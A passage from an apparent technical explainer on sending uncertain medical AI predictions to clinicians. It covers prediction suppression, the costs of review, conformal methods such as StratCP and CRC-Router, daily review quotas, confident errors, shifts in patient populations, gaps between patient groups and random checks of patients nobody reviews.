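Real routing rules would also select different cases from those in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. That study withheld predictions that were mostly wrong, but uncertainty measures also flag many correct ones, as in the retinal study by Leibig and colleagues. Clinicians may react differently to a referral if they often receive cases that the model got right.

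### Suppressing unreliable predictions

Hospitals could use the same idea without dividing the patients. In prediction suppression, a clinician decides every case, and the system hides predictions that are highly uncertain or likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency-department records from two American hospitals. The tasks were to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and at discharge which would return within 30 days.

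Brown and colleagues took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how the clinicians would respond to the model. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome. They always accepted such a prediction for some groups, such as elderly patients and those with severe complaints, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. A second model, the auditor, chose which predictions to suppress.

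The table gives the AUROC with a realistic prediction model. The last column gives the best of three suppression methods.

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Some suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
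| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The model was better than the clinicians at triage, and suppression removed some of its useful advice. The clinicians were better at discharge, where suppression prevented most or all of the harm from showing them all of the model's advice. The combination did better than both the clinician and the model alone only in the discharge task at Vanderbilt, using an auditor that predicted which cases had high model uncertainty. At the Boston hospital, the clinicians would have done better at discharge without the model.

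A hospital should therefore find out whether its clinicians or its model are more accurate on a task before suppressing predictions. The sizes of the gains are less reliable, because the simulated clinician always keeps the original decision when the system hides a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues' results call that assumption into question. If hidden predictions led real clinicians to miss more disease, suppression would do worse than the table suggests.

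### What to show the reviewer

Showing an uncertain prediction can mislead a radiologist, but telling a clinician that the model has withheld one may lead them to miss disease. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, propose that the display should depend on why the model is uncertain. If the case itself is ambiguous, the clinician would see a summary of the competing options. If the model was trained on too few similar cases, the clinician would see only the clinical data, with no recommendation.

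In the earlier example with five models, the reviewer would see competing options for patient K, on whom the models agreed, and no recommendation for patient L, on whom they disagreed. A hospital that routes by total entropy would have to calculate the models' disagreement separately to decide what to show the reviewer. Wimmer and colleagues question whether such measures separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge, and their doubts apply here too.

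LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe about a hypothetical AI agent that prescribes drugs and escalates some cases. About 60% thought that ambiguous and unfamiliar cases needed fundamentally different approaches to review.

| Preferred display | Ambiguous case | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

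Clinicians clearly preferred to see competing options in ambiguous cases, but they were split on unfamiliar cases, and some wanted both displays. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system. The survey measured what clinicians want to see, but not how accurately they decide after seeing it.

The experiments give reasons for caution about both displays. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, although they saw probabilities rather than a list of options. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians missed more disease when the system withheld predictions, although they could still see other predictions for the same patient. A hospital could compare the two displays by randomly assigning one to each referred patient. It would need to count missed diagnoses and false alarms separately, because in Jabbour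 and colleagues' experiment, compared with no AI, withholding predictions significantly raised the false negative rate but did not significantly lower overall accuracy.

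## What does review cost, and how large should the reviewed share be?

The ovarian ultrasound study defined the best review share for each model as the one with the highest F1. These shares ranged from about 5% to 40%, but the calculation left out the doctors' time. A hospital that has to pay for reviews should often review a smaller share, depending on what a review costs compared with an error.

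### What a review costs

The most obvious cost of review is the clinician's time, which varies widely between tasks. A radiologist reads a screening mammogram in 30 to 60 seconds, according to the Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI, clinicians spent more than ten minutes on each case.

Reviews also take clinicians' attention from other patients. The Norwegian study found that halving the number of mammogram readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload, because reading is quick and radiologists also examine women with symptoms. A 44% cut in readings, like MASAI's, may therefore free less time for other patients than it seems to.

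Some reviews lead to further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI system at 12 German screening sites. The system tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, but radiologists still had to read them. The radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer, so about 94 women without cancer had further tests for each cancer found. The mean reading time was 39 seconds. If both readers took that long, they spent about 168 hours reading for each cancer found.

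Review may also make patients wait. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate that skipping molecular tests when a model diagnoses glioblastoma from ordinary tissue slides saves about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650 per case.

### Why equal numbers of reviews can cost different amounts

Two routing rules that send clinicians the same number of patients may take different amounts of their time. No published study appears to have compared reading times with a measure of uncertainty separate from the AI's score, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions. The closest evidence is reading times grouped by the score itself. In the German study, the median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 99 seconds for those rated highly suspicious, and 30 seconds for those in between.

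The examinations in between probably most resemble those that uncertainty routing would send for review. They took about twice as long as the normal ones but a third as long as the most suspicious ones. Part of the 99 seconds probably comes from the system itself, because it prompts radiologists to look again if they find nothing suspicious in a high-scoring examination. Medians are also a poor basis for planning staff time. The mean for normal examinations was more than twice the median, so a minority of long readings took up much of the time.

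The difference is smaller for chest X-rays. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists in South Korea. When the AI's results were hidden, the radiologists averaged 13.1 seconds on X-rays with low abnormality scores and 18.4 seconds on those with high scores. The study excluded the longest readings, about 12% of the total, so it may understate the time that difficult cases need. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports that consultants in Singapore, reading without AI, took 88.1 seconds on mammograms with cancer and 73.1 seconds on those without. Reviews of cases chosen by predicted risk may therefore take longer on average than reviews of cases chosen at random.

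Showing the reviewer the model's output can also add time. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, median reading time rose with AI from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 seconds for a senior one.

If the hospital has a fixed number of hours instead of a fixed number of reviews, it should rank patients by gain per minute of review. Suppose one review prevents 0.20 errors on average and takes four minutes, and another prevents 0.15 and takes two. The second ranks higher because it prevents more errors per minute (0.075 compared with 0.05).

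### When to stop reviewing

The total cost of a routed system has three parts:

total cost = (sum of mᵢ over retained patients) + (sum of hᵢ over reviewed patients) + c × number of reviews

As before, mᵢ and hᵢ are the model's and the clinician's expected losses, and c is the cost of one review divided by the cost of an average error. If an average error costs $2,000 and a review costs $50, c is 0.025.

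Sending one more patient to a clinician removes mᵢ from the total and adds hᵢ and c. The total therefore changes by

c − (mᵢ − hᵢ) = c − gainᵢ

which is negative as long as the gain is larger than c. The hospital should review patients in order of gain and stop when the next patient's expected gain equals the cost of one review.

In the invented hospital from the previous section, the model alone makes 178 errors in 1,000 patients. Reviewing the 200 least certain patients prevents 30 errors, reviewing the next 200 prevents 10, and reviewing the 200 after that adds 4 errors. The table gives the total cost if each error costs $2,000.

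| Patients reviewed | Errors | Total cost at $50 per review | At $200 | At $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 178 | $356,000 | $356,000 | $356,000 |
| 200 | 148 | $306,000 | $336,000 | $376,000 |
| 400 | 138 | $296,000 | $356,000 | $436,000 |
| 600 | 142 | $314,000 | $404,000 | $524,000 |

The cheapest of these options is to review 400 patients if each review costs $50, 200 if it costs $200, and none if it costs $400. At $200 per review, reviewing 400 patients has the same total cost as reviewing nobody, even though it prevents 40 errors. The gains from additional reviews are also likely to fall in practice. In the hospital-coding simulation, when cases were selected by financial impact, the first tenth of reviews removed 27.2% of the error and the second tenth removed another 16 percentage points.

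Pricing an error is harder than pricing a review, but a hospital can work backwards from the share of patients it already reviews. If it reviews 400 patients and the last 200 reviews prevent 10 errors, it pays for 20 of those reviews for each error prevented. It can then ask whether preventing an error is worth the cost of 20 reviews.

The rule becomes simpler if predicted risks are calibrated, all errors count equally and the clinician errs at a constant rate e. For a patient with predicted risk p, the model's expected loss is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the hospital should review every patient for whom this loss is greater than e + c, where c is the cost of a review. With an error rate of 0.10 and a review cost of 0.05, the hospital should review everyone with a predicted risk between 0.15 and 0.85. The review share is the proportion of patients in this range.

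### A fixed share or a fixed error limit

Most hospitals can't change the number of clinicians on duty from day to day, so a fixed share is easier to staff. But the number of errors can then rise without any change in the number of reviews. If a new scanner increases the model's errors by half in every group of the invented hospital, 200 reviews leave 132 errors among retained patients, up from 88.

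A hospital that instead limits these errors to 88 would have to increase its reviews from 200 to about 320, and it might not have the staff. The workload also depends on the quality of the routing rule. In the test by Liu and colleagues, one method had to defer nearly twice as many patients as another to reach the same F1.

A strict limit on risk can also raise the average loss. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) compares a rule that limits risk with one that minimises expected loss. In a COVID-19 task, the limit cut severe errors from 4.46% to 0.30% but raised the average modelled loss from 0.391 to 1.360. In another task, it cut severe errors from 3.22% to 0.66% and raised the loss only from 1.137 to 1.216. A hospital should therefore estimate how much a limit would raise the loss for its own patients before adopting it.

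### How StratCP selects patients

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* presents StratCP, a method for medical foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to particular tasks. StratCP limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among the patients whose cases the model decides.

Its selection method comes from Jin and Candès (2022). *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* explains why ordinary conformal prediction is not enough. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible answers and guarantees that, over all cases, the set contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. But the errors can concentrate among cases with only one answer in the set, which are the ones a hospital would leave to the model. In a test on drug candidates, only 3% of which were active, about 80% of the candidates identified as active using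 90% sets were inactive.

Suppose a hospital has 999 past patients with known diagnoses and 100 new patients. It wants the model to diagnose one type of tumour without review, with an expected error rate of at most 5% among those diagnoses. A simple version of the method has five steps:

1. The model gives every patient a score for this tumour type.
2. For each new patient, the hospital counts the past patients without this tumour type who scored at least as high. It adds 1 and divides by 1,000. If nine past patients did, the result, called a conformal p-value, is 0.01.
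3. It multiplies the p-value by the number of new patients. Here 0.01 × 100 = 1, so about one new patient without this tumour type should score that high.
4. It divides this by the number of new patients who actually score that high. If there are 20, the estimated error rate among them is 1/20, or 5%.
5. It finds the lowest score at which the estimate is within the limit, and the model decides everyone with that score or a higher one.

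StratCP gives each patient it defers a set of possible diagnoses to guide further tests or expert review. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so sets calibrated on all patients would contain the correct diagnosis too rarely. StratCP instead calibrates the sets only on past patients whom the same rule would have deferred.

The table compares StratCP with standard conformal prediction at a 5% limit. IDH is a gene whose mutations help doctors to classify brain tumours.

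| Task | Standard conformal prediction | StratCP |
|---|---|---|
| 39 eye conditions | 97.5 patients selected, 4.0% wrong | 119.2 selected, 4.8% wrong |
| IDH mutation | 9.6% wrong | 4.6% wrong |
| Brain-tumour survival of at least 18 months | 2.1 patients selected | 36.6 selected, 4.6% wrong |

For eye conditions, StratCP let the model decide for roughly a fifth more patients, partly because its error rate came closer to the permitted limit. For IDH mutations, the standard method exceeded the limit.

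Jin and colleagues estimate that avoiding molecular tests could save $12.5 million a year in the United States, or about 7,600 cases at $1,650 each. If the model's error rate reached the 5% limit, around 380 of those patients would have a wrong diagnosis, and a complete calculation would have to subtract the harm to them. Jin and colleagues list prospective trials as future work.

### How CRC-Router sets its thresholds

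*CRC-Router* limits a different quantity, the probability that the system accepts a finding and is wrong about it. This probability is calculated over all cases, not only the accepted ones. If a system accepts half of all cases and wrongly accepts 5% of all cases, it is wrong on 10% of the cases it accepts.

For each of 14 chest X-ray findings, a small network estimates the probability that the model's answer is wrong. Its inputs are the predicted risk, that risk's entropy, the disagreement among five models, their average individual entropy and a measure of how unusual the image is. The system accepts a finding if this probability is below a threshold.

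Conformal risk control sets the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the expected loss on a new case stays within a limit α if the threshold satisfies

(n × average loss on calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss on one case. For wrong acceptances, B is 1. With 999 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the system can make up to 49 wrong acceptances among them, since (49 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.05. The hospital sorts the cases by estimated error probability and raises the threshold until just before the 50th wrong acceptance.

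With a 5% limit on wrong acceptances, CRC-Router accepted 91.3% of findings, averaged over the 14 types, and wrong acceptances made up 3.9% of cases. Accepting everything would have raised that to 9.2%. When accepting about the same share, routing by the model's confidence alone gave a rate of 4.5%, and routing by ensemble disagreement gave 6.5%. Thirteen of the 14 types stayed within the limit, but pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) reached 5.9%.

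Removing the predicted risk reduced coverage by 6.2 percentage points, more than removing any other feature. Removing the disagreement among models reduced it by 3.1 points, and removing the entropy reduced it by 0.9. Entropy already gives the distance of the predicted risk from 0.5, so without the predicted risk the router lacks only which side of 0.5 it is on. Errors were therefore probably more common on one side, which closeness to 0.5 alone would miss.

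The 91.3% coverage is a share of findings, so the share of X-rays that need review can be higher than 8.7%. If escalations of different findings were unrelated, about 72% of X-rays would have at least one escalated finding. The real figure is probably lower, because difficult findings tend to occur together, but a hospital should base its staffing on the number of X-rays with an escalated finding.

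The workload also changed with the data. When the router worked with MedRAX, a chest X-ray agent, it escalated 18.5% of findings in one collection and 31.6% in another, with the same method of estimating uncertainty and the same 5% limit.

### What the guarantees assume

Both methods assume that past and new patients are exchangeable, which roughly means that they resemble random draws from the same population. This assumption often fails when a hospital uses thresholds set elsewhere. The guarantees also hold only on average across patients, so a method can meet them and still do poorly in smaller groups. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) found that prediction sets with 90% coverage overall had only 82% coverage among patients with little missing data.

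Conformal risk control also guarantees its limit only on average over many possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, with the share of polyp area missed limited to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit.

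The variation is larger with fewer calibration cases. With a 5% limit and 100 cases, the real rate of wrong acceptances would typically be between about 3% and 7%. With fewer than 19 cases, no case can be accepted under the formula, because 1 / (n + 1) is above 5%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) point out that large calibration sets are often infeasible in medicine (*A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications*).

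Clinicians' errors are difficult to include because the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues also requires that a more cautious threshold never increase the loss on any case. Wrong acceptances meet this condition, because escalating a finding can only remove one. But if the loss also counts clinicians' errors, it increases when a patient the model had right is sent to a clinician who gets the case wrong. A hospital that uses either method therefore limits only the errors the model makes alone, and has to measure the effect of review separately.

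### Daily quotas when patients arrive one at a time

An emergency department can't rank a whole day's patients before it decides about the first one, so it has to set a threshold in advance.

Suppose a department sees 100 patients a day and can review 20. It sets its review threshold at the level of uncertainty that 20% of past patients exceeded. If today's patients are similar and arrive independently, an average of 20 a day will exceed the threshold, with a standard deviation of 4. On about 44% of days, more than 20 will exceed it. If the department stops after 20 reviews, it will review an average of 18.4 patients a day, and about 1.6 patients a day who exceed the threshold will miss review because they arrived after the limit was reached.

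With a higher threshold, the department would rarely run out of reviews. If 13% of patients exceeded it, that would happen on about one day in 60, but the department would use only 13 of its 20 reviews on an average day.

It could also adjust the threshold during the day:

share of next patients to send = reviews left / patients still expected

If 50 patients have arrived and the department has used 14 reviews, 6 remain for the next 50 patients, so it should raise the threshold to send only the most uncertain 12%. If it has used 6 reviews, it can send 28%. Adjusting the threshold this way uses nearly the whole quota, but two identical patients may be treated differently because they arrived at different times. A weekly quota would reduce this problem because the standard deviation is 20% of a daily quota of 20, but less than 8% of a weekly quota of 140.

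These calculations fail if the patients change, as the liver-tumour study found when it applied one site's cut-off at other sites. A department should therefore regularly recalculate its cut-off using data from recent patients.

A hospital can apply CRC-Router's thresholds to patients one at a time, although the number of escalations will vary. StratCP's threshold depends on the batch size. In the example with 100 new patients, the model decided those with p-values up to 0.01. For a patient who arrives alone, the same calculation allows a p-value up to 0.05. The false discovery rate for a batch of one is the probability that the model decides the patient and is wrong, so if the model decides a fifth of such patients, a 5% limit would allow a quarter of its decisions to be wrong. *CAP* (2024) handles cases that arrive in sequence, but it calibrates prediction sets for cases that a separate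 rule has already selected, so it doesn't decide which patients to leave to the model. A hospital could instead group patients into batches, but they would wait longer for a decision.

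## Which errors remain among the patients nobody reviews?

Patient D in the ten-patient example is ill but has a predicted risk of only 0.11, so neither uncertainty routing nor risk routing sends D to a clinician when clinicians review 20% of patients. This is a confident error, and the most worrying errors of this kind are those in which the model rates a sick patient as low-risk.

Even a calibrated model makes some confident errors. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 700 have a predicted risk of 0.02, and 14 of those are ill. Whether patients are routed by uncertainty or by predicted risk, clinicians review this group only after the other 300 patients, and about one review in 50 finds someone ill. Other confident errors occur because the predicted risk is wrong, for example when a patient gets a risk of 0.02 although a fifth of similar patients are ill. A rule that uses only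 the predicted risk treats this patient the same as everyone else with a risk of 0.02.

Switching to another measure of uncertainty may not help much. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) applied five uncertainty methods to images of skin lesions and counted how many of them misclassified each image. Entropy generally rose with this count but dipped on the images that nearly all the methods misclassified. The methods also gave high uncertainty to largely the same images, so an image with low uncertainty under one method probably had low uncertainty under the others.

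One possible cause is that the models seemed to treat a measurement marker in the image as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Koole and colleagues noticed that almost all the harmless lesions with very low entropy had such a marker. But clinicians measure lesions that worry them, so a model that relies on the marker could confidently classify a cancer as harmless. Koole and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

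Referral still removed most errors. The deep ensemble's error rate was 7.4% across all images and 2.5% on those left after the most uncertain 20% were referred. For every 100 images, 2 of the original 7.4 errors went unreviewed.

### Measuring false reassurance

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tried to reduce confident errors by changing how a model learns. Their models read hospital discharge summaries and predict outcomes such as death within seven days of discharge, which happened to 0.88% of patients. CURA adds two penalties to the usual training. One pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the event rate among the 100 or 200 most similar patients. The other penalises confidence in wrong predictions:

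penalty = −(1 − a) × ln u − a × ln(1 − u)

Here a is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, and u is the entropy of the predicted risk in bits. At a predicted risk of 0.02, u is 0.14. The penalty is about 1.92 if the patient dies and 0.19 if the patient survives, so a confident miss carries ten times the penalty of a confident correct answer.

Wang and colleagues define the false reassurance rate as the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk and uncertainty are both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate in four of the five prediction tasks. Monte Carlo dropout had a slightly lower rate than CURA in the fifth task, predicting death in hospital.

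In this definition, entropy below 0.1 already means a predicted risk below about 1.3% or above about 98.7%, so the condition on risk only excludes the high-risk group. The false reassurance rate is therefore the share of sick patients with a predicted risk below about 1.3%. Slightly raising every patient's predicted risk could lower this rate without making the model any better at identifying who will die.

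The other safety test in the study avoids this problem because it depends on the patients' order. Wang and colleagues ranked patients by uncertainty, left a growing share of the most certain ones to the model, and counted missed events per 1,000 patients. If the model handled everyone and missed every death within seven days, the count would be 8.8. CURA missed fewer events than the other methods at most automated shares. Its AUROC on this task was also higher (0.892, compared with 0.852 for ordinary training), so better discrimination probably explains part of the improvement. With two other language models, CURA raised the AUROC by at most 0.001, so it could prevent fewer missed deaths with those models.

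The predicted risks also remained inaccurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. CURA reduced the Brier score for death within seven days from 0.032 to 0.015, but a model that gave every patient the same risk of 0.88% would score about 0.009. CURA probably scores worse because its training gives extra weight to the rare deaths, which raises the predicted risks. All the records came from one hospital centre, and no clinician reviewed the patients the model would have referred.

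### When accuracy rises but missed disease remains

Accuracy among the patients nobody reviews can be high even when most of the remaining errors are missed disease. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to detect abnormalities in images of the digestive tract, using 837 images of one resolution. To imitate a change of equipment, they tested the networks on 5,909 images of other resolutions. They then kept only the 25% of images with the lowest entropy.

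| | All 5,909 images | The most certain 1,477 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Specificity | 84.5% | 98.5% |
| Sensitivity | 46.1% | 61.1% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives a sensitivity of 41.7% and a specificity of 87.4% for all images, so the size of the improvements is uncertain.)

The figures for the retained images imply that about 525 of them showed an abnormality, and that the networks missed about 204 of those and raised only about 14 false alarms. Missed abnormalities therefore made up more than nine in ten of the remaining errors, and about 18% of the images that the networks confidently called normal were abnormal. This suggests that, at least for these images, abstention does not reliably sort out the confident normal cases, as Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude it does.

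When doctors reviewed three quarters of the images, choosing by entropy still left fewer missed abnormalities in the rest than choosing at random would have, 204 compared with about 336. But a hospital that relied on the accuracy figure could easily overlook those 204.

### When patients differ from the training data

In the endoscopy study, when the image resolution changed, the model's uncertainty rose for correct predictions but fell for wrong ones. A hospital therefore may not be able to rely on uncertainty to send a model's errors on unfamiliar patients to review. The table compares the change of resolution with an ordinary test, in which the training and test images were a random split of the same collection.

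| | Ordinary test | Change of resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.723 |
| Average entropy, correct predictions | 0.095 | 0.290 |
| Average entropy, wrong predictions | 0.509 | 0.406 |

Entropy therefore became much worse at separating correct predictions from errors, just as errors became more common. Temperature scaling, fitted on some of the new images, brought the predicted probabilities close to the observed frequencies again, but it doesn't change how the images rank by entropy, so the same images would go to review. Resolution may not be the only cause of the decline, because the networks also had far fewer training images than in the ordinary test, and images with different resolutions may show different diseases.

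Uncertainty does sometimes rise when images are unfamiliar. In the skin study, images from one Australian hospital had a white background, while those from the other sources had a black one. The Australian images had the highest average entropy of any source and the lowest accuracy. A hospital can't know in advance whether uncertainty will rise for unfamiliar patients, and the guarantees of StratCP and CRC-Router don't cover them.

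Predicted risks can also become wrong when the disease looks exactly the same but is more or less common. If sick patients look as they did before, and so do healthy ones, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

correct odds = model's odds × (odds of disease in the new population / odds of disease in the old one)

Of the patients used to train the invented hospital's model, 12% were ill. The table shows the actual risk that patients with each predicted risk would have in two other clinics.

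| Model's predicted risk | Real risk if 3% of patients are ill | Real risk if 30% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

In the clinic where 30% are ill, the patients whom the model rates as safest are three times as likely to be ill as it predicts. Uncertainty routing also picks the wrong patients there, because it still starts with those at a predicted risk of 0.50, although those at 0.20 now have a real risk closest to 0.5. In the clinic where 3% are ill, it should start with the patients at 0.90. Risk routing sends the same patients as before, because correcting the predicted risks doesn't change their order. A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can make this correction before it applies either rule.

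### Stated confidence on brain scans

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, show how much such a change can affect a model's stated confidence. They tested eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. Some slices came from patients treated for glioma (a type of brain tumour) and the rest from healthy volunteers. Each model answered whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

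For the glioma patients, the researchers tried every possible confidence threshold after seeing the results. No threshold for any model kept even a small set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less. When the limit was 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of slices and the other models at most 2.5%.

The main problem was that confidence depended more on which answer a model gave than on whether the answer was right. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.97 when it answered "yes" and 0.91 when it answered "no", regardless of whether it was correct. Among the glioma slices, 70% of which showed an abnormality, its "yes" answers were more often right than its "no" answers, so higher confidence went with correct answers. In healthy volunteers every "yes" was wrong, and the relationship reversed, as it did in all eight models.

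Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also calculated the effect of prevalence alone, using Gemma-4-12B's sensitivity of 61.6% and specificity of 70.2% in the glioma patients. Its "yes" answers would be wrong 17% of the time if 70% of slices were abnormal, and 81% of the time if 10% were. A threshold that keeps the confident answers would work tolerably in the first population and very badly in the second.

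Testing only healthy people would also have favoured the wrong models. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit in the volunteers without deferring any slices, but it missed more than half of the abnormal slices from glioma patients. Confidence was also of little use for flagging small tumours, because the models' average confidence was almost the same for the smallest abnormalities as for large ones, even though their sensitivity for the smallest ranged from 3% to 46%.

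The models tested were open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The correct answers came from tumour outlines drawn on several types of scan, and some abnormalities may not be visible on the single slice given to the model. Four models were also tested on only large abnormalities and normal slices well away from any abnormality, and there was still no acceptable set at the 5% limit for any of them.

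### Larger gaps between groups of patients

Having clinicians review uncertain patients can also help some groups much more than others. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of the 800 patients in one group and 60% of the 200 in another, and clinicians review the most uncertain 20% of each group. In the larger group, the reviewed patients include 60 of the model's 80 errors, so accuracy on the unreviewed patients rises to 97%. In the smaller group, the model is often confident when it is wrong, so the reviewed patients include only 16 of its 80 errors, and accuracy on the unreviewed patients stays at 60%. The accuracy gap between the groups is 30 percentage points among all patients but 37 among unreviewed patients, although overall accuracy is higher among unreviewed patients (about 90%, compared with 84% among all patients).

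If clinicians made no mistakes on the cases they reviewed, final accuracy across all patients would be 97.5% in the larger group and 68% in the smaller one. The gap would be about the same as without review, but patients in the smaller group would be 13 times as likely as the others to get a wrong answer, up from four times.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports gaps in accuracy between groups in five data sets. One contained chest X-rays of people with and without pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. As the model abstained on more X-rays, average accuracy on the rest rose, but accuracy in the worst group sometimes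 fell and otherwise improved little.

Jones and colleagues got better results by training models to do well on the group with the highest error. Accuracy then rose in every group as the models abstained more. The method needs a group label for each training patient, which hospitals may not have recorded. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also uses group labels in training but doesn't need them for new patients. It trains a separate predictor for each group and learns when to use each predictor, a clinician or both. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy, equality and clinicians' workload on several medical image collections.

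The usual comparison of patients by recorded characteristics may miss the largest gaps between groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for groups in the data itself, which found larger differences than that comparison did. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, although differences in how common the disease was may explain part of that range.

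A hospital that compares only AUROCs could miss racial differences in false positive rates. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), the false positive rate differed significantly by race in all 117 chest X-ray models when every patient had the same decision threshold. The median gap was 21 percentage points, compared with 3 expected by chance. The AUROC differed significantly in only 40 of the models.

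For some groups, there are too few cases to know which errors remain. The skin study had almost no malignant test images from people with the darkest skin type, and only three to six for each of the next two darkest types. Entropy was lower for darker skin, which Koole and colleagues attribute to the lack of malignant cases. Uncertainty routing would therefore send fewer of these patients to a doctor, with hardly any evidence that this is safe.

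*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises the concern that if a model is more uncertain about an under-represented group, clinicians will more often decide without AI for that group and with AI for other patients. Whether this harms the group depends on which kind of decision is better. None of these studies followed patients through a clinic that used a routing rule, so the effect on real care is unknown.

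### Checking retained patients at random

A hospital can't learn the error rate among the patients nobody reviews from its targeted reviews, because the routing rule selects patients who differ from the rest. In the invented hospital, the model is wrong about half of the patients whom uncertainty routing sends for review and about 7% of the rest. The hospital can estimate the error rate among the rest from the predicted risks, but only if they are calibrated, which it also needs to check. Following patients until disease appears can take years, as with interval cancers in breast screening.

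A random sample of retained patients avoids this selection bias. If clinicians check n of them and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, e, is the solution of

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. For 300 checks it is 1.0%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. One error in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three errors would raise it to about 2.6%.

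A bound of 1% is useful for a common disease but almost useless for a rare one. In the CURA study, 0.88% of patients died within seven days. If a model missed every one of those deaths, a random sample of 300 patients would still contain no misses about 7% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks. Small groups are similarly difficult, because a group that makes up a tenth of the sample gets 30 checks, and finding no errors among them only shows that its error rate is probably below 9.5%. The hospital can check a larger share of small groups, as long as it picks patients at random within each group and weights the results accordingly.

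Serious failures are much easier to find. In the endoscopy test, the networks were wrong about 14.8% of the retained images. Checking thirty of those images at random would reveal four or five errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%.

Random checks reduce the number of targeted reviews. Suppose the invented hospital uses 4 of its 40 reviews per 1,000 patients for random checks, and the reviewer is always right. Reviewing a patient at 0.50 corrects half an error on average, while randomly checking a retained patient corrects about 0.07. The hospital then corrects about 18.3 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 20. After 300 random checks, it has seen 75,000 patients and corrected about 128 fewer errors than it would have with targeted reviews alone. That is about 9% of the 1,500 it could have corrected.

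That is a substantial loss if the model works as expected. If it doesn't, the checks may be the only way to find out quickly that the other reviews are going to the wrong patients. A hospital could check more retained patients when it first installs a model or changes its scanners, and fewer once the results are stable. The checks are most informative if reviewers don't see the model's answer, and if a second reader or a further test settles disagreements. If reviewers miss the same disease as the model, the measured error rate will be too low, however many patients they check.
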